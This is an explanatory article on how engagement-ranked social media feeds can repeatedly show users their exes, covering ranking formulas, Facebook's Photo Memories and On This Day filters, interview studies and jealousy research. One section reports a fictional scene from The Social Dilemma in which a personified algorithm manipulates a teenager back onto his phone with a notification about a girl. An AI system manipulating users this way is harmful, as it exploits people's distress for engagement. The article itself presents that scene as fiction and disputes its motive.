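# How engagement-ranked feeds come to favour provocative content, including images of exes

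## How does an engagement-ranked feed decide what to show?

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts a user sees on opening an app such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X. Early feeds mostly showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Twitter worked roughly that way until 2016. The large platforms now default to engagement ranking, ordering posts by how much engagement a statistical model predicts each one will get from that particular user. Engagement covers the actions a platform can record on a post, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time.

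A common story is that nobody programmed feed algorithms to show people pictures of their exes, but the algorithms learned that these pictures keep people on the app, so they keep showing them. This story combines three claims that need quite different evidence.

The mildest claim is that feeds show people their exes, and a screenshot can confirm any single case. Anthony Pinter, in a Valentine's Day article from the University of Colorado Boulder (2022), uses the term "social periphery" for the mutual friends, old tagged photos and shared events that surround a relationship. Platforms use ties like these to suggest new contacts, so an ex's new partner can look like a very good match in the data and appear as a suggested friend.

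A stronger claim is that a system learned that exes raise engagement. Showing this would require evidence from inside the model, or an experiment comparing the system's predictions for an ex's posts with its predictions for similar posts from other people.

The strongest claim is that a system provokes users in order to keep them using it. Supporting this would require a company document that describes that aim, or a system that was rewarded in training for what users do long after they see a post and was found to pick upsetting posts because they increased later use.

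Through its normal ranking process, a feed can repeatedly put images of someone's ex at the top of their screen, even if no part of the system is designed to provoke. Following a post through the system shows how this happens.

### From a thousand posts to one list

In Facebook's own account of its ranking, *How does News Feed predict what you want to see?*, Lada, Wang and Yan (2021) start with the inventory, which is every post that a friend, group or page has shared with the user since the last login. This came to more than a thousand posts a day for each of more than two billion users. Two rules add older posts to the inventory. One returns posts that the user didn't scroll far enough to see, and the other returns posts the user has already seen if friends have since started an interesting conversation in the comments. An ex's announcement of a new relationship would seem to fit the second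 rule if mutual friends reply with congratulations, though Lada and colleagues don't use this example.

A lightweight model then cuts the pool to about 500 posts, so that slower, more powerful models can score each one. Around the same point, the system runs integrity checks that reduce the reach of problematic content. These checks don't affect a photo of an ex on holiday, because it breaks no rule.

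The system then makes a separate prediction for each kind of action. One model estimates the probability that this user will like this post, another the probability of a comment, and another the dwell time, which is how long the post will stay on the user's screen, whether or not they react to it. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan summarises the method as looking at how similar users engaged with similar posts. Similarity is based mostly on behaviour. Two users are similar if they have engaged with many of the same posts, and two posts are similar if many of the same users have engaged with them.

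Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes a partial list of what goes into its estimates. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, which the company last updated in June 2026, one model predicts whether a user has a "deep/strong intent" to engage with posts from a particular connection. Its inputs include:

- the total number of actions, such as likes and comments, that the user has taken with that person
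- the share of the user's recent comments that went to that person's posts
- how much the user has searched for that person

This causes difficulty after a breakup. Two people who dated for three years have probably left each other many likes and comments, and the one who is hurting may be searching for the other every night. Meta does not publish how far back the total count reaches or how much each input contributes, so nobody outside the company can tell how long a past relationship keeps affecting the ranking.

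Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* includes predictions of how much time the user will spend on the author's profile after seeing a post, and how likely the first post on the screen is to keep the user in the feed for the rest of the session. It also includes an estimate of how likely the user is to "enjoy" a post, for which Meta lists three signals: whether the user takes a positive action such as liking or commenting, how much time the user spends on the post, and the type of media, which sets how much viewing time to expect. Half a minute spent staring at a picture is the same viewing time whether the user is dismayed or delighted. For suggested posts from accounts the user may not follow, Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* includes predictions of how long the user will look and whether they will take a screenshot.

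Some signals lower a post's rank. Facebook counts how often in the past seven days a user has quickly scrolled past the same friend's posts, and uses this to predict whether they will scroll past the next one. Hiding a post also means the user sees fewer like it. The system isn't designed to favour or suppress an ex's posts, so they move down the feed if the user flinches and scrolls on, and up if the user stops to look.

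### The score

By now the system has a whole set of predictions for each post and needs one number to sort by. In the usual design that number is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_k p_k$$

Each $p$ is the predicted probability of one action (or, for viewing time, a predicted duration). Each $w$ is a weight, in effect the number of points that action is worth. The trade site Social Media Today reprinted Facebook's version, which has this form. X released the code for its main feed in January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026) and, in the accompanying notes, also describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement probabilities.

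The models learn the probabilities from data. In the version of Facebook's formula that Narayanan pieced together from leaked documents, people set the weights by hand, and the weights can reverse an order without any prediction changing. Take a friend's running video and an article about the Milky Way, with made-up numbers. The video has a 0.30 chance of a like and a 0.02 chance of a comment; the article has 0.10 and 0.06. If likes and comments both earn one point, the video wins by 0.32 to 0.16. If a comment earns ten points, the article wins by 0.70 to 0.50. (Facebook's real point values, for a measure it called "meaningful social interactions", have a history of their own.)

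A weight can also count against a post. In the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023, the predicted chance of negative feedback, such as a tap on "not interested", counted heavily against a post, according to a separate analysis from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Users can therefore push unwelcome posts down, but only if they give this feedback.

Lada and colleagues note that if a person rarely takes some action, its predicted probability is close to zero, so it has almost no effect on how that person's feed is ranked. Few people like or comment on photos of an ex with someone new. If the ranking formula also gives points for clicks and viewing time, these will make up nearly all of such a photo's score.

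A last pass adjusts the list for variety. Facebook describes a rule that varies the types of content, so that a user does not get several videos in a row. Narayanan notes that platforms also spread out posts by the same person or on the same topic, because a user who engages with one person's posts would otherwise get a feed full of them.

### Logging and retraining

As the user scrolls, the platform records what they do with every post it shows, including posts they don't react to. Engineers then retrain the models on those records so that the next predictions fit the observed behaviour better. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves records on over half a million videos. Ratings and survey answers are scarce by comparison. YouTube's researchers explained in 2016 that they trained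 on what people watched, rather than on thumbs up or down, because they had orders of magnitude more viewing data.

The logs need some correction. People look more at posts near the top, so a click on the first post is weaker evidence of interest than a click on the sixth. A post that nobody saw leaves no record, so platforms deliberately show some posts whose appeal they are unsure about.

The predictions are still unreliable for any single post. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and Narayanan puts the figure at only a little over 5% even for TikTok. The models are useful because small improvements in the odds add up over billions of posts.

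### Why nobody has to label the ex

A system can favour pictures of exes without containing any entry for "ex" or "upsetting".

In the simplest case, a feed can predict engagement by counting past engagement. In a note on why platforms rank by engagement, the economist Tom Cunningham says that two counts are often the most important predictors: how often the user has engaged with similar items, such as those by the same author, and how often other users have engaged with this item. A feed using these counts can rank an ex's new photo highly without using the fact that the two people were once a couple. The photo scores highly on the first count if the user keeps opening the ex's profile, and on the second if many other users are engaging with it.

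More elaborate models can find categories that nobody gave them. Narayanan illustrates this with matrix factorisation, which became prominent through a contest Netflix launched in 2006 to improve its film recommendations. The data form a grid with a row for each user, a column for each video, and in each cell how much the user liked the video. Most cells are empty. The algorithm searches for a small set of hidden attributes. It gives each video an amount of each attribute and each user a taste for each, choosing the values that together reproduce the filled cells as closely as possible. It can then use these values to fill in the empty cells. If the real pattern is that some videos are funny and some are informative, the algorithm will find attributes corresponding to "funny" and "informative", though only as numbered columns without names. With enough data, film genres emerge in the same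 way.

The original technique is too slow for a feed with billions of posts, but its successors keep the general idea. They place users and posts as points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so that a user is close to the posts they are likely to engage with. Such a model could in principle come to represent a group like "people whose posts this user looks at for a long time but never likes". Exes would presumably fall into that group, and so might rivals, crushes and a disliked boss. The model would not learn to separate them unless the user behaved differently towards their posts.

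The claim that "the system learned that exes raise engagement" can mean two things. It may mean that a model learned that one account raises one user's engagement, and the account happens to belong to an ex. The published signals make this very plausible. Or it may mean that a model learned a general pattern across many users, something close to the category of former partners, and applies it to people whose own history shows no sign of it. This is mathematically possible, but it is a bigger claim, and the design of ranking systems alone cannot establish it.

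Nobody needed to build a theory of jealousy into the ranking either. Social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but in Narayanan's account their expertise goes into the design of the apps, and very little human insight about what makes a good recommendation goes into the ranking. His example is online advertisements that feature earwax and toenail fungus. These appear because of low click rates rather than malice. So few people click on any advertisement that a picture counts as a success if it tempts one viewer in a thousand, perhaps out of morbid curiosity, and the system gets no signal from the people who recoil. TikTok likewise has no direct measure of heartbreak. Wolfe points out in *The breakup loop and why the TikTok algorithm may keep you heartbroken*, a New York Times article of July 2026, that the app cannot read emotions; it tracks watch times, scrolling speed,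 likes, shares and comments.

### Why companies rank this way

Facebook (2021) said it ranks posts because promotional posts and acquaintances who post constantly would otherwise bury posts from the people a user is closest to. This argument has some support, since Instagram reported that by 2016, just before it began ranking, users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. But favouring the people a user is closest to can be a problem after a breakup, because until recently that person was the ex.

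The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) puts more emphasis on financial incentives. A platform that sells advertising benefits from getting as many clicks and views as it can in the short term, and companies reward their product teams for short-term gains in usage.

Cunningham thinks the leaders of these companies care most about retention rather than engagement. Retention means whether users keep coming back over weeks and months, and companies often measure it by daily active users. In his account, engagement is a means to retention, and leaders would choose retention if the two conflicted. They use engagement as a proxy when ranking posts because no one can directly observe how much a single post contributes to retention. That effect shows up only in experiments on large groups over time, whereas a click can be linked to a particular post within seconds.

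Engagement seems to work as a proxy for retention. Cunningham reports that in experiments, users with engagement-ranked feeds typically show 1–9% more long-run daily activity than users with chronological feeds, and spend 10–99% more time. These ranges are loose, and amount to "single digits" and "double digits". The figure for time spent has published support, but the figure for retention, which matters more to his argument, rests mostly on his own knowledge of the industry. In three-month experiments that Meta ran in 2020, chronological ranking cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, which means users spent roughly 25% and 11% more time on the ranked feeds. In a 2018 Facebook experiment, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still dropping. Neither set of results included the effect on daily users. Still, it would be odd for so many competing companies to keep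 a system that drove their users away.

If he is right, it is in companies' own interest to drop posts that attract clicks but put people off. YouTube did something similar in 2012, when it switched from maximising clicks to maximising watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention later rose. However, companies can only correct the problem if they notice it. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year, and it could learn this only because it ran the test for that long. Companies never test most feed changes for that long, and Cunningham says that individual teams often work to short-term engagement targets because these are easier to measure.

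### Four invented posts

Suppose a system has to order four posts for one user and has made the predictions below. The numbers are invented, and the probabilities are far higher than real ones to make them easier to read.

| Post | Click | Like | Comment | Viewing time | User would say it was worth seeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of an ex with a new partner | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 25 seconds | 0.15 |
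| Friend's holiday photo | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 seconds | 0.70 |
| Angry political post | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 15 seconds | 0.35 |
| Local news | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 20 seconds | 0.60 |

If the company ranks by clicks only, the formula gives a click a weight of one and everything else a weight of zero. The photo of the ex comes first at 0.40, followed by the angry political post at 0.20, the friend's holiday photo at 0.15 and the local news at 0.12. The top two are the posts this user would be least likely to call worth seeing. Each of the other columns would give a different order.

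The predictions in this example can be accurate. In a hundred cases like this one, the user clicks on the photo of the ex about forty times, as the model predicted, but would call it worth seeing only about fifteen times. The click log records the clicks but not the user's opinion of the photo, so engineers who retrain the model on that log find no error to correct.

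## Has a platform's algorithm been shown to push images of exes?

Platforms have shown people their exes many times, and Facebook acknowledged the problem as early as 2010. But nobody appears to have published evidence that a ranking system learned that exes raise engagement, or that one used them to provoke people into staying. Most of the record concerns Facebook, starting with a small box at the side of the page.

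### Photo Memories

Facebook launched a feature called Photo Memories in May 2010. HuffPost's *Facebook Photo Memories Will Now Censor Pictures Of Your Ex* (2010) describes it as a sidebar of photographs that friends had uploaded between six and twelve months earlier, meant to help users reconnect with old friends and catch up on pictures they had missed. If a user's relationship had ended in the past six months, every picture from that period had been uploaded before the breakup.

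The Village Voice's *Facebook Will No Longer Torture You Ruthlessly With Painful Memories* quotes the trade blog Inside Facebook as explaining that the box's algorithm picked photos based on which friends the user interacted with most. People interact a lot with a boyfriend or girlfriend, so the box showed partners disproportionately, and it kept doing so after the couple split up. A writer at Mashable, quoted by HuffPost, found that only about one photo in ten showed anyone other than the writer's girlfriend. The explanation fits what users were seeing, but it didn't come from Facebook. Ubergizmo's *Facebook To Stop Showing You Pictures Of Your Ex* (2010) offers only a guess that the method involved wall posts or how often a user looked at someone's pictures.

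Under a rule like this, an ex can stay at the top for a long time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system counts interactions over the past twelve months, and that a user has 50 a month with a partner and 5 a month with each close friend. On the day of the breakup, the partner's count is 600 and each friend's is 60. If the two people then cut all contact, the ex's count is still 450 after three months and takes eleven months to drop below a close friend's. It takes longer if the user keeps opening the ex's photos and the system counts those visits.

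One user, Julie, complained that the box kept showing her ex with a new partner and that the ex's face appeared every time she logged on. Another, who signed himself Torn, wrote "All I see are pictures of my ex", according to MediaPost's *Facebook Stops Showing Pictures of Your Ex* (2010). A protest group on Facebook passed 500 members. Facebook had about 500 million members then, so the complaints show that the problem was real but give very little indication of how common it was.

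Facebook made the change in October 2010, and Adweek's *This Week's Headlines on Inside Facebook* (2010) dates the blog's report of it to the 19th. Sam Odio, a project manager for Facebook's photo features, told users that the box would no longer show tagged photos of friends they had previously been in a relationship with. According to Peck's *Facebook tweaks site to hide pictures of users' former lovers*, Odio admitted that people might still see an ex if they had never declared the relationship on Facebook, and might still see their current partner next to that partner's exes. McHugh's *Facebook Photo Memories won't display your exes* points out that users who had jokingly listed a roommate as their partner would lose the roommate's photos too.

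Peck also noticed that Facebook had to keep a record of people's exes in order to hide them. So at least one Facebook system explicitly labelled former partners by the end of 2010, and the only documented use of that label was to hide them.

Photo Memories is good evidence that a platform's software showed people their exes, since the company accepted the complaint and changed the software. It does little to show that the system had learned anything about exes, though. The interactions that pushed an ex to the top had mostly happened during the relationship, and a simple count of those interactions would produce the same result even if every user ignored the Photo Memories box. It is unknown whether clicks on the box affected which photos the software chose.

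The episode is evidence against deliberate provocation, because Facebook removed the pictures about five months after launch. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had recently described the same problem at a press conference about automatic lists of close friends, as a fault he expected interaction-based ranking to have. He said that nobody wants to open a list of the people they focus on most and see someone they are flirting with at the top, next to an ex-boyfriend, especially with other people looking over their shoulder.

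MediaPost's writer called the angry reactions a "backhanded compliment" to Facebook because they showed how engaging it was. But he doubted that many advertisers would want to appear beside a picture that left the viewer melancholy or furious. An advertising business has reasons to avoid upsetting its users as well as to hold their attention.

### Finding a couple from their friends

Odio's fix depended on users declaring their relationships. In *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties* (2014), Lars Backstrom of Facebook and Jon Kleinberg of Cornell University showed that the pattern of people's friendships is often enough to identify their partners, even when they haven't declared the relationship.

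The obvious method is to look for the friend with whom a user shares the most mutual friends. This tends to pick out a colleague or an old classmate, because workplaces and schools produce dense groups in which everybody knows everybody. Backstrom and Kleinberg instead measured what they called dispersion, which is high when the mutual friends of two people do not know one another. For a user $u$ and a friend $v$, the basic version is

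$$\text{disp}(u,v) = \sum_{s,t} d_v(s,t)$$

where the sum runs over every pair $s,t$ of their mutual friends. The term $d_v(s,t)$ is 1 if $s$ and $t$ are not friends with each other and have no friend in common within the user's network apart from $u$ and $v$. Otherwise it is 0.

Suppose a user and a colleague have six mutual friends, all of whom work in the same office. Six people make fifteen pairs, and the dispersion is 0 because the people in every pair know each other. The user and their partner also have six mutual friends: two of the user's colleagues, two cousins and two school friends. The two colleagues know each other, as do the two cousins and the two school friends, which accounts for three pairs. If nothing else connects the groups, the other twelve pairs each add a point and the dispersion is 12. A partner gets to know people from every part of someone's life, and few other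 friends do.

Backstrom and Kleinberg tested the measure on about 1.3 million Facebook users who had declared a partner. A refined version ranked the partner first among all of a user's friends about half the time, compared with about a quarter of the time when friends were ranked by number of mutual friends.

A system that can identify an undeclared partner could in principle hide an undeclared ex. It could also mistake an ex for a current partner, because mutual friends usually stay connected after a couple separates. The paper found that declared relationships were more likely to end within two months if the measure had failed to identify the partner. That is a statistical hint about a couple's future, but it can't establish whether two particular people have already split up. The paper is sometimes cited as a sign of how much Facebook knows about people's love lives, which is fair, but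 it contains no test of whether users click on their exes.

### Tools for hiding an ex

By 2015, companies were letting users choose whose pictures to hide. That October, Google let users of its Photos app block particular people from a feature that brought back pictures from past years (Luckerson, 2015, *Google's new feature will help you get over your ex*).

Facebook followed in November with a test of the tool that became known as Take a Break, which appeared when someone changed their relationship status. According to Fortune (2015), it let a user see less of a former partner's name and profile picture without unfriending or blocking them. The ex's posts stayed out of the user's News Feed, and Facebook stopped suggesting the ex's name when the user wrote a message or tagged a photo. The tool could also limit what the ex saw of the user.

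Take a Break applied to the main feed and covered new posts as well as old photos. Facebook would probably not have built it if ordinary ranking already kept exes out of people's feeds. It left the decision to the user, which is reasonable because many people stay on good terms with their exes. But the prompt could appear only if the user had listed a relationship status to change.

Facebook's On This Day, launched in 2015, resurfaced users' posts and photos from the same date in earlier years. In 2016 Facebook described how it automatically filtered these memories. Users had told its researchers that a memory that was pleasant when posted could become unpleasant later. Facebook said it couldn't predict how someone would react to a memory years afterwards, so it built the system in stages.

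Facebook first applied fixed rules that removed memories with exes or blocked people, and any memory the user had already dismissed. It then applied the user's own preferences, which could exclude particular people or dates. A machine-learning model ranked the remaining memories. Facebook trained this model continuously on how people used the feature, including which memories they shared or dismissed. The model also used the user's age and country, the post's type and age, and labels from an image-recognition system that could identify a cat, a beach or the Eiffel Tower in a photo.

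If the rules remove an ex's photo before ranking, the model can't put it in the News Feed, however many clicks it might have attracted. The user never sees the photo there, so the model gets no record of how the user would have responded. For exes that the rules caught, Facebook had therefore stopped the feed from learning whether they hold people's attention.

The rules couldn't filter out every painful memory. Facebook applied the automatic filters to memories in the News Feed, while the preferences, which users had to set themselves, also covered the On This Day page and notifications. Photos that didn't show the ex could also be painful. Pinter told The Conversation about a person who was upset by an old photo from a beach holiday the couple had taken together, even though the ex wasn't in it. A rule that filters by person would miss such a photo, and an image-recognition system would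 label it "beach".

Facebook's description of On This Day is the company's account of its own good intentions, and it gives no figures for how many exes the filter removed or missed. Still, it is the clearest public description of how a learning system at a large platform handled former partners, and it shows engineers filtering them out. The filter covered only memories. Facebook ranked an ex's new posts as usual unless the user had muted, unfollowed or blocked that person.

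### Nineteen interviews

The most detailed study of these encounters is *Am I Never Going to Be Free of All This Crap?* (2019), for which Pinter, Jiang and colleagues interviewed 19 adults in the United States. All of them had had an unexpected and upsetting encounter with content about an ex on Facebook. The researchers found participants through public posts on social media and through a related class at a large public university.

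The participants were twelve women and seven men, aged 19 to 46. Ten had been married to the ex. By the 15th interview, the researchers were no longer finding new themes, and they did four more to explore the ones they had. The interviews lasted 30 to 90 minutes, and nearly all were by phone. The encounters happened between six days and five years after the breakup.

Six people had met upsetting content in the News Feed, ten in On This Day, and eleven in what the researchers call shared spaces, such as event pages, groups and the comments under a mutual friend's photo. (Some people had more than one kind of encounter.)

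The News Feed cases come closest to the popular story. A 24-year-old man opened Facebook and saw at the top of his feed that his ex-girlfriend was in a new relationship. A 21-year-old woman had the same experience after two days without opening Facebook. The announcement at the top of her feed was two days old, and many people had already liked it, including people she knew.

One would expect engagement ranking to do this with an announcement that mutual friends had already liked. But a simple rule that put every relationship announcement near the top of the feed would have the same result. Neither she nor the researchers could tell which had happened.

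The items that upset people in On This Day had usually been happy ones. A 34-year-old man who was divorcing after 13 years of marriage saw an old message in which his wife called him the best husband ever. This feature accounts for many of the encounters, even though Facebook's filter for exes had been described publicly by then. Possible reasons are that a divorcing couple may still be listed as married on Facebook, that the filter relied on the system recognising the ex, and that some people were looking at the On This Day page rather than the News Feed. Another man had deleted everything to do with a relationship from his timeline, but On This Day still showed him items from his profile that had never been on the timeline.

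Ranking was least involved in the shared spaces. A man of 28, whose ex-boyfriend had unfriended him, saw the ex in the comments on a mutual friend's picture. Seeing him there was upsetting, although nothing the ex wrote was. A woman of 38 had blocked her ex-husband, his family and their mutual friends. Facebook then suggested as friends the relatives of a woman who was married at the time to her ex-husband's new girlfriend.

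#### Whom people blamed

Most participants held Facebook responsible, though they weren't sure how it had happened. A 19-year-old man asked why a company that could show him an ad for something he had searched for once couldn't work out that he hadn't interacted with his ex in almost two years. He thought the system was careless, not designed to upset him.

Others blamed themselves. The paper's title comes from a 28-year-old woman who considered herself good with technology and felt she had failed when something about her ex reached her. Still others blamed people they knew. One woman asked her family to stop liking her ex-husband's pictures, which was sensible because relatives' likes can make a post appear in someone's feed.

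None of this shows how the ranking worked. Pinter and colleagues cite earlier research in which people based their theories about their News Feed on their own experiences, and those theories didn't match how the system was designed. They suggest that some participants blamed people because people were easier to understand and influence than the system.

#### Why unfriending failed

Only four of the 19 had unfriended or blocked anyone, although friends usually advise blocking an ex. Seven were still Facebook friends with their ex. Several said unfriending was too strong a step. The 21-year-old woman thought it made things permanent, and the 24-year-old man worried about having to send a new friend request if he and his ex got on again in six months.

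The man with the 13-year marriage could block his ex-wife, but he was also friends with people from her high school and with an aunt and uncle of hers whom he liked. "Like where does it stop?" he asked. An earlier study that Pinter and colleagues cite found that 90% of people keep the online connections they made through a partner.

Even thorough blocking can fail because of these connections, the social periphery. A 38-year-old woman kept seeing posts about her former mother-in-law's daily blog. She clicked once and found it full of her ex-husband's life, including his wedding to his new wife. Hiding her ex-husband's own posts would not have prevented this. A filter that relies on tags will also miss a group photo that a mutual friend posts without tagging the ex.

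Pinter and colleagues attribute much of the problem to how platforms estimate closeness. In 1973 the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined the strength of a tie by the time two people spend together, the emotional intensity, the intimacy and the favours they do each other. Social networks estimate these from things they can count, such as mutual friends and how often and how recently two people communicate. By nearly all of these measures, a recent ex is one of the strongest ties a person has. The researchers say that Facebook "certainly" uses tie strength of this kind in ranking, and the inputs that Meta now publishes broadly support this.

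They conclude that upsetting encounters are a by-product of systems that don't account for the social context of their data. Jed Brubaker, the paper's senior author, made the same point in the University of Colorado Boulder's *How social media makes breakups much worse* (2020). He said algorithms are very good at finding patterns in clicks, likes and the timing of posts, but nobody has designed them to pick up the nuance in how people deal with each other.

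#### What such a sample cannot show

The study can't show how common upsetting encounters are, because everyone in it had already had one. Ten of the 19 participants had one in On This Day, but that proportion can't be applied to all Facebook users, or even to those who had been through a breakup. People who saw an ex's post and felt nothing weren't eligible, nor were people whose feeds had stopped showing them the ex.

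The study also has no comparison group of posts. To show that a feed pushes exes, a study would need to check whether an ex's posts appear higher, or more often, than posts by other friends who post as much and get as many likes. Someone scrolling past fifty posts from friends will remember the one from their ex, and some participants were recalling events from a year or two earlier.

The researchers had interviews but no logs, so they don't know how long anyone looked at the upsetting post, whether they clicked, or whether they spent more or less time on Facebook afterwards. The study is strong evidence that feeds and other Facebook features show people their exes in ways that can hurt, but it can't establish whether a model learned to favour exes. The researchers' explanation, that the systems lack context, seems more likely than deliberate provocation, but it is also an interpretation,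 since they had no access to the ranking system.

The same group's later work shifted to what people choose to keep or remove after a breakup. For *Behold the Once and Future Me*, Pinter and Brubaker (2022) interviewed 11 women about how they managed the photos, posts and connections that remained. In CU Boulder Today's *Tips to avoid your ex on social media this Valentine's Day*, from the same year, Pinter said it was "fair to speculate" that platforms keep something like a top ten of the people each user interacts with.

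### The scene in The Social Dilemma

The 2020 film *The Social Dilemma* adds a motive, which the complaints and interviews mostly lack. Directed by Jeff Orlowski and released on Netflix, it combines interviews with former technology executives and a drama about a teenager called Ben. Machine Vision UiB's *The Social Dilemma (AI manipulates Ben)* describes how one actor plays three men who represent the algorithm on Ben's phone. They watch him, talk about him and decide what to send him.

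In the transcript published by Scraps from the Loft (2020), Ben has agreed to give up his phone for a week. When the three men discover he has gone, they switch to "resurrection mode". They find 13,694 people in his region who behave like him and check what is popular with them. Political content has a 62.3 percent chance of keeping him engaged long term, but they decide that isn't good enough to lead with. They have already tried tagged photos, invitations, current events and a message from a girl at his school.

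One of the men suggests a girl called Ana. Ben liked all her posts for months and then stopped. The man calculates "a 92.3 percent chance of resurrection" if they send Ben a notification about her, and a colleague adds that it should include her new friend. When Ben's phone buzzes and he picks it up, the men celebrate and go back to selling advertisements. When one of them wonders whether the feed is good for Ben, the other two say no.

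This scene is fiction, but it contains the whole popular story. The system works out from data that Ana will bring Ben back to the app, so it shows her to him and picks the news most likely to hurt. The screenwriters made up the 92.3 percent figure, and the film cites no experiment or company document to support it. Nobody in the scene calls Ana an ex, though most viewers would assume she is one or something close. And the men send Ben a notification to bring him back to his phone, which is a different decision from how high to place a post once he is scrolling.

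In one of the real interviews, Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, says that the companies know when people are looking at photos of their former partners. He is talking about tracking. He doesn't say in that passage that a ranking system has found a general rule about exes, and it doesn't follow from what he says.

The other interviewees are more careful than the drama. Jeff Seibert, a former Twitter executive, explains that engineers give the computer a goal and it learns how to reach it. Each day, he says, it gets slightly better at choosing posts that keep people in the product, and nobody really understands how. Earlier he says he deeply believes that nobody intended the consequences. Santa Clara University's *The Social Dilemma is a half missed opportunity* mainly criticises the film for showing three scheming men in the drama after its experts explain that harm requires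 no ill intent.

People were complaining about Photo Memories ten years before the film, but the film gave the story a memorable form, and later writers often take the motive for granted. The Established's *Breakups are brutal*, for example, tells readers that app algorithms "feed off your heartbreak" by serving them their ex's content. Other writers hedge. Creative Collaboration's *Why social media algorithms hurt after a breakup* (2024) describes a hypothetical user who unfollows an ex on Instagram and finds a tagged photo of them at the top of the feed the next day, and it names the algorithm as the "likely" cause. Wolfe says only that breakup videos on TikTok "could" increase engagement.

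### The missing test

No known engineer's account, leaked document or published test seems to show that a ranking model has learned that exes raise engagement. Such evidence may exist among the internal papers released through leaks and lawsuits, or in company files that nobody outside has seen. It is quite plausible, though, that a model could learn that a particular user engages with a particular account, which happens to be an ex's.

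Facebook could probably have answered this question with its own data. It had a record of declared exes by 2010, and it introduced filters for them in two features. Sandy Parakilas, who worked at Facebook in 2011 and 2012, says in *The Social Dilemma* that companies like Facebook constantly ran small experiments on their users. Facebook could have run one by leaving the filter off for a random group of users and comparing how often they clicked with how often other users did. Neither Odio's statement nor the 2016 account of On This Day includes any figures of this kind.

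Even then, a higher click rate for exes would not by itself show that being an ex attracts clicks. Users generally click more on people they once interacted with a great deal, so exes should be compared with friends who have a similar history. Suppose users click on 8% of posts by declared exes, 3% of posts by friends overall, and 8% of posts by friends with whom they once exchanged as many likes and comments as with their exes. The exes' posts would rank very high, but only because the users had once been close to them. If the figure for friends with a similar history were 5% instead, something about being an ex would be attracting extra clicks, and it would be worth checking whether the model's predictions reflected this.

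Researchers outside the company could do part of this by asking volunteers to share records of their feeds, whether or not anything had upset them, and to mark which accounts belong to former partners. With enough volunteers, the records would show how often exes appear and whether their posts rank higher than those of comparable friends. They would not show what the model had learned, because an ex's post can reach the top for several reasons.

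## Why do people click on what makes them jealous, and what does it do to them?

An ex's post can rise in an engagement-ranked feed only if the user is likely to interact with it, which with exes usually means looking at it. The popular story therefore depends partly on the claim that people will look at things that hurt them.

Jealousy gives people a reason to click. *More Information than You Ever Wanted* (Muise, Christofides and Desmarais, 2009), a study of students on Facebook, uses a definition of jealousy that covers the thoughts, feelings and actions that follow a threat to someone's self-esteem or relationship. Checking up on a partner is one such action. The paper also lists four situations that tend to provoke jealousy: the partner shows interest in someone else, someone else shows interest in the partner, the partner is in touch with an ex, or the partner appears in an ambiguous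 scene.

Many Facebook posts are ambiguous because they come with so little context. Suppose a man sees a stranger's comment, "great night!", under his girlfriend's photo. He opens the stranger's profile to find out who it is. He may learn that the stranger is her cousin and stop wondering. Or he may find a picture of his girlfriend with a group in a restaurant, and now he also wants to know why she never mentioned the dinner. Looking is a sensible way to try to reduce his uncertainty, but it can also add to it. Such questions get harder to settle after a breakup, because people who have just split up often can't ask each other.

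### Does Facebook make people jealous, or do jealous people use Facebook?

Muise and colleagues surveyed 308 undergraduates with an average age just under 19, 231 of whom were women. They measured jealousy with 27 questions answered on a seven-point scale, such as how likely the student was to become jealous after a partner added an unknown person of the opposite sex as a friend. Students also reported how much time they spent on Facebook, which averaged 39 minutes a day. The researchers tested whether time on Facebook predicted jealousy after accounting for gender, general proneness to jealousy, trust, self-esteem, commitment and uncertainty about the relationship.

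It did, but it explained only 2% of the variation in students' jealousy scores. Gender and general proneness to jealousy together explained 46%.

The association between jealousy and time on Facebook could arise in more than one way. *Friendship jealousy and interaction needs*, a paper about the Chinese app WeChat, gives the common explanation that people who spend longer on a social network have more chances to see something ambiguous and misread it. Jealous people may also spend longer on Facebook because they are checking on a partner. Muise and colleagues think both happen and form a feedback loop, in which jealousy leads someone to check a partner's page, where they find more to be jealous about.

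The researchers proposed this loop but didn't test it. They questioned each student only once, so they couldn't see whether jealousy or Facebook use came first. They asked about total time on Facebook, including time spent on people other than the partner. A third of the students weren't dating anyone and presumably answered many of the questions hypothetically. One question on the jealousy scale also asked how likely the student was to monitor a partner's activities on Facebook. Anyone who does a lot of that will score higher on jealousy and spend more time on the site, so the scale probably creates some of the association between the two.

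The students' comments fit the loop better than the statistics do. Of the 68 who answered an open question about jealousy, about seven described trouble limiting their time on Facebook or on a partner's page. One had recently broken up with her boyfriend and said she always found herself going back to check for new pictures.

Later studies tested more directly whether jealousy makes people search. For *Creeping or just information seeking* (2013), researchers put participants in one of three situations meant to provoke jealousy and recorded how long they then spent searching a simulated version of Facebook. Greater jealousy about a current partner went with longer searches among women but shorter ones among men. In a one-week diary study by Marshall, Bejanyan and colleagues (2013), people high in attachment anxiety, meaning a strong fear of rejection and a need for closeness, checked their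 partner's page more often, and daily jealousy partly explained this.

### Looking up an ex

These studies mostly concern current partners. People looking up an ex have less at stake, in one sense, because there is no longer a relationship to protect, but many still do it. *Facebook Surveillance of Former Romantic Partners* (2012), by the social psychologist Tara Marshall, cites research in which over half of the college students admitted looking through an ex's photos to find pictures of the ex with a new partner. This is much like the click in the popular story, except that the students searched for the picture instead of being shown it by the feed.

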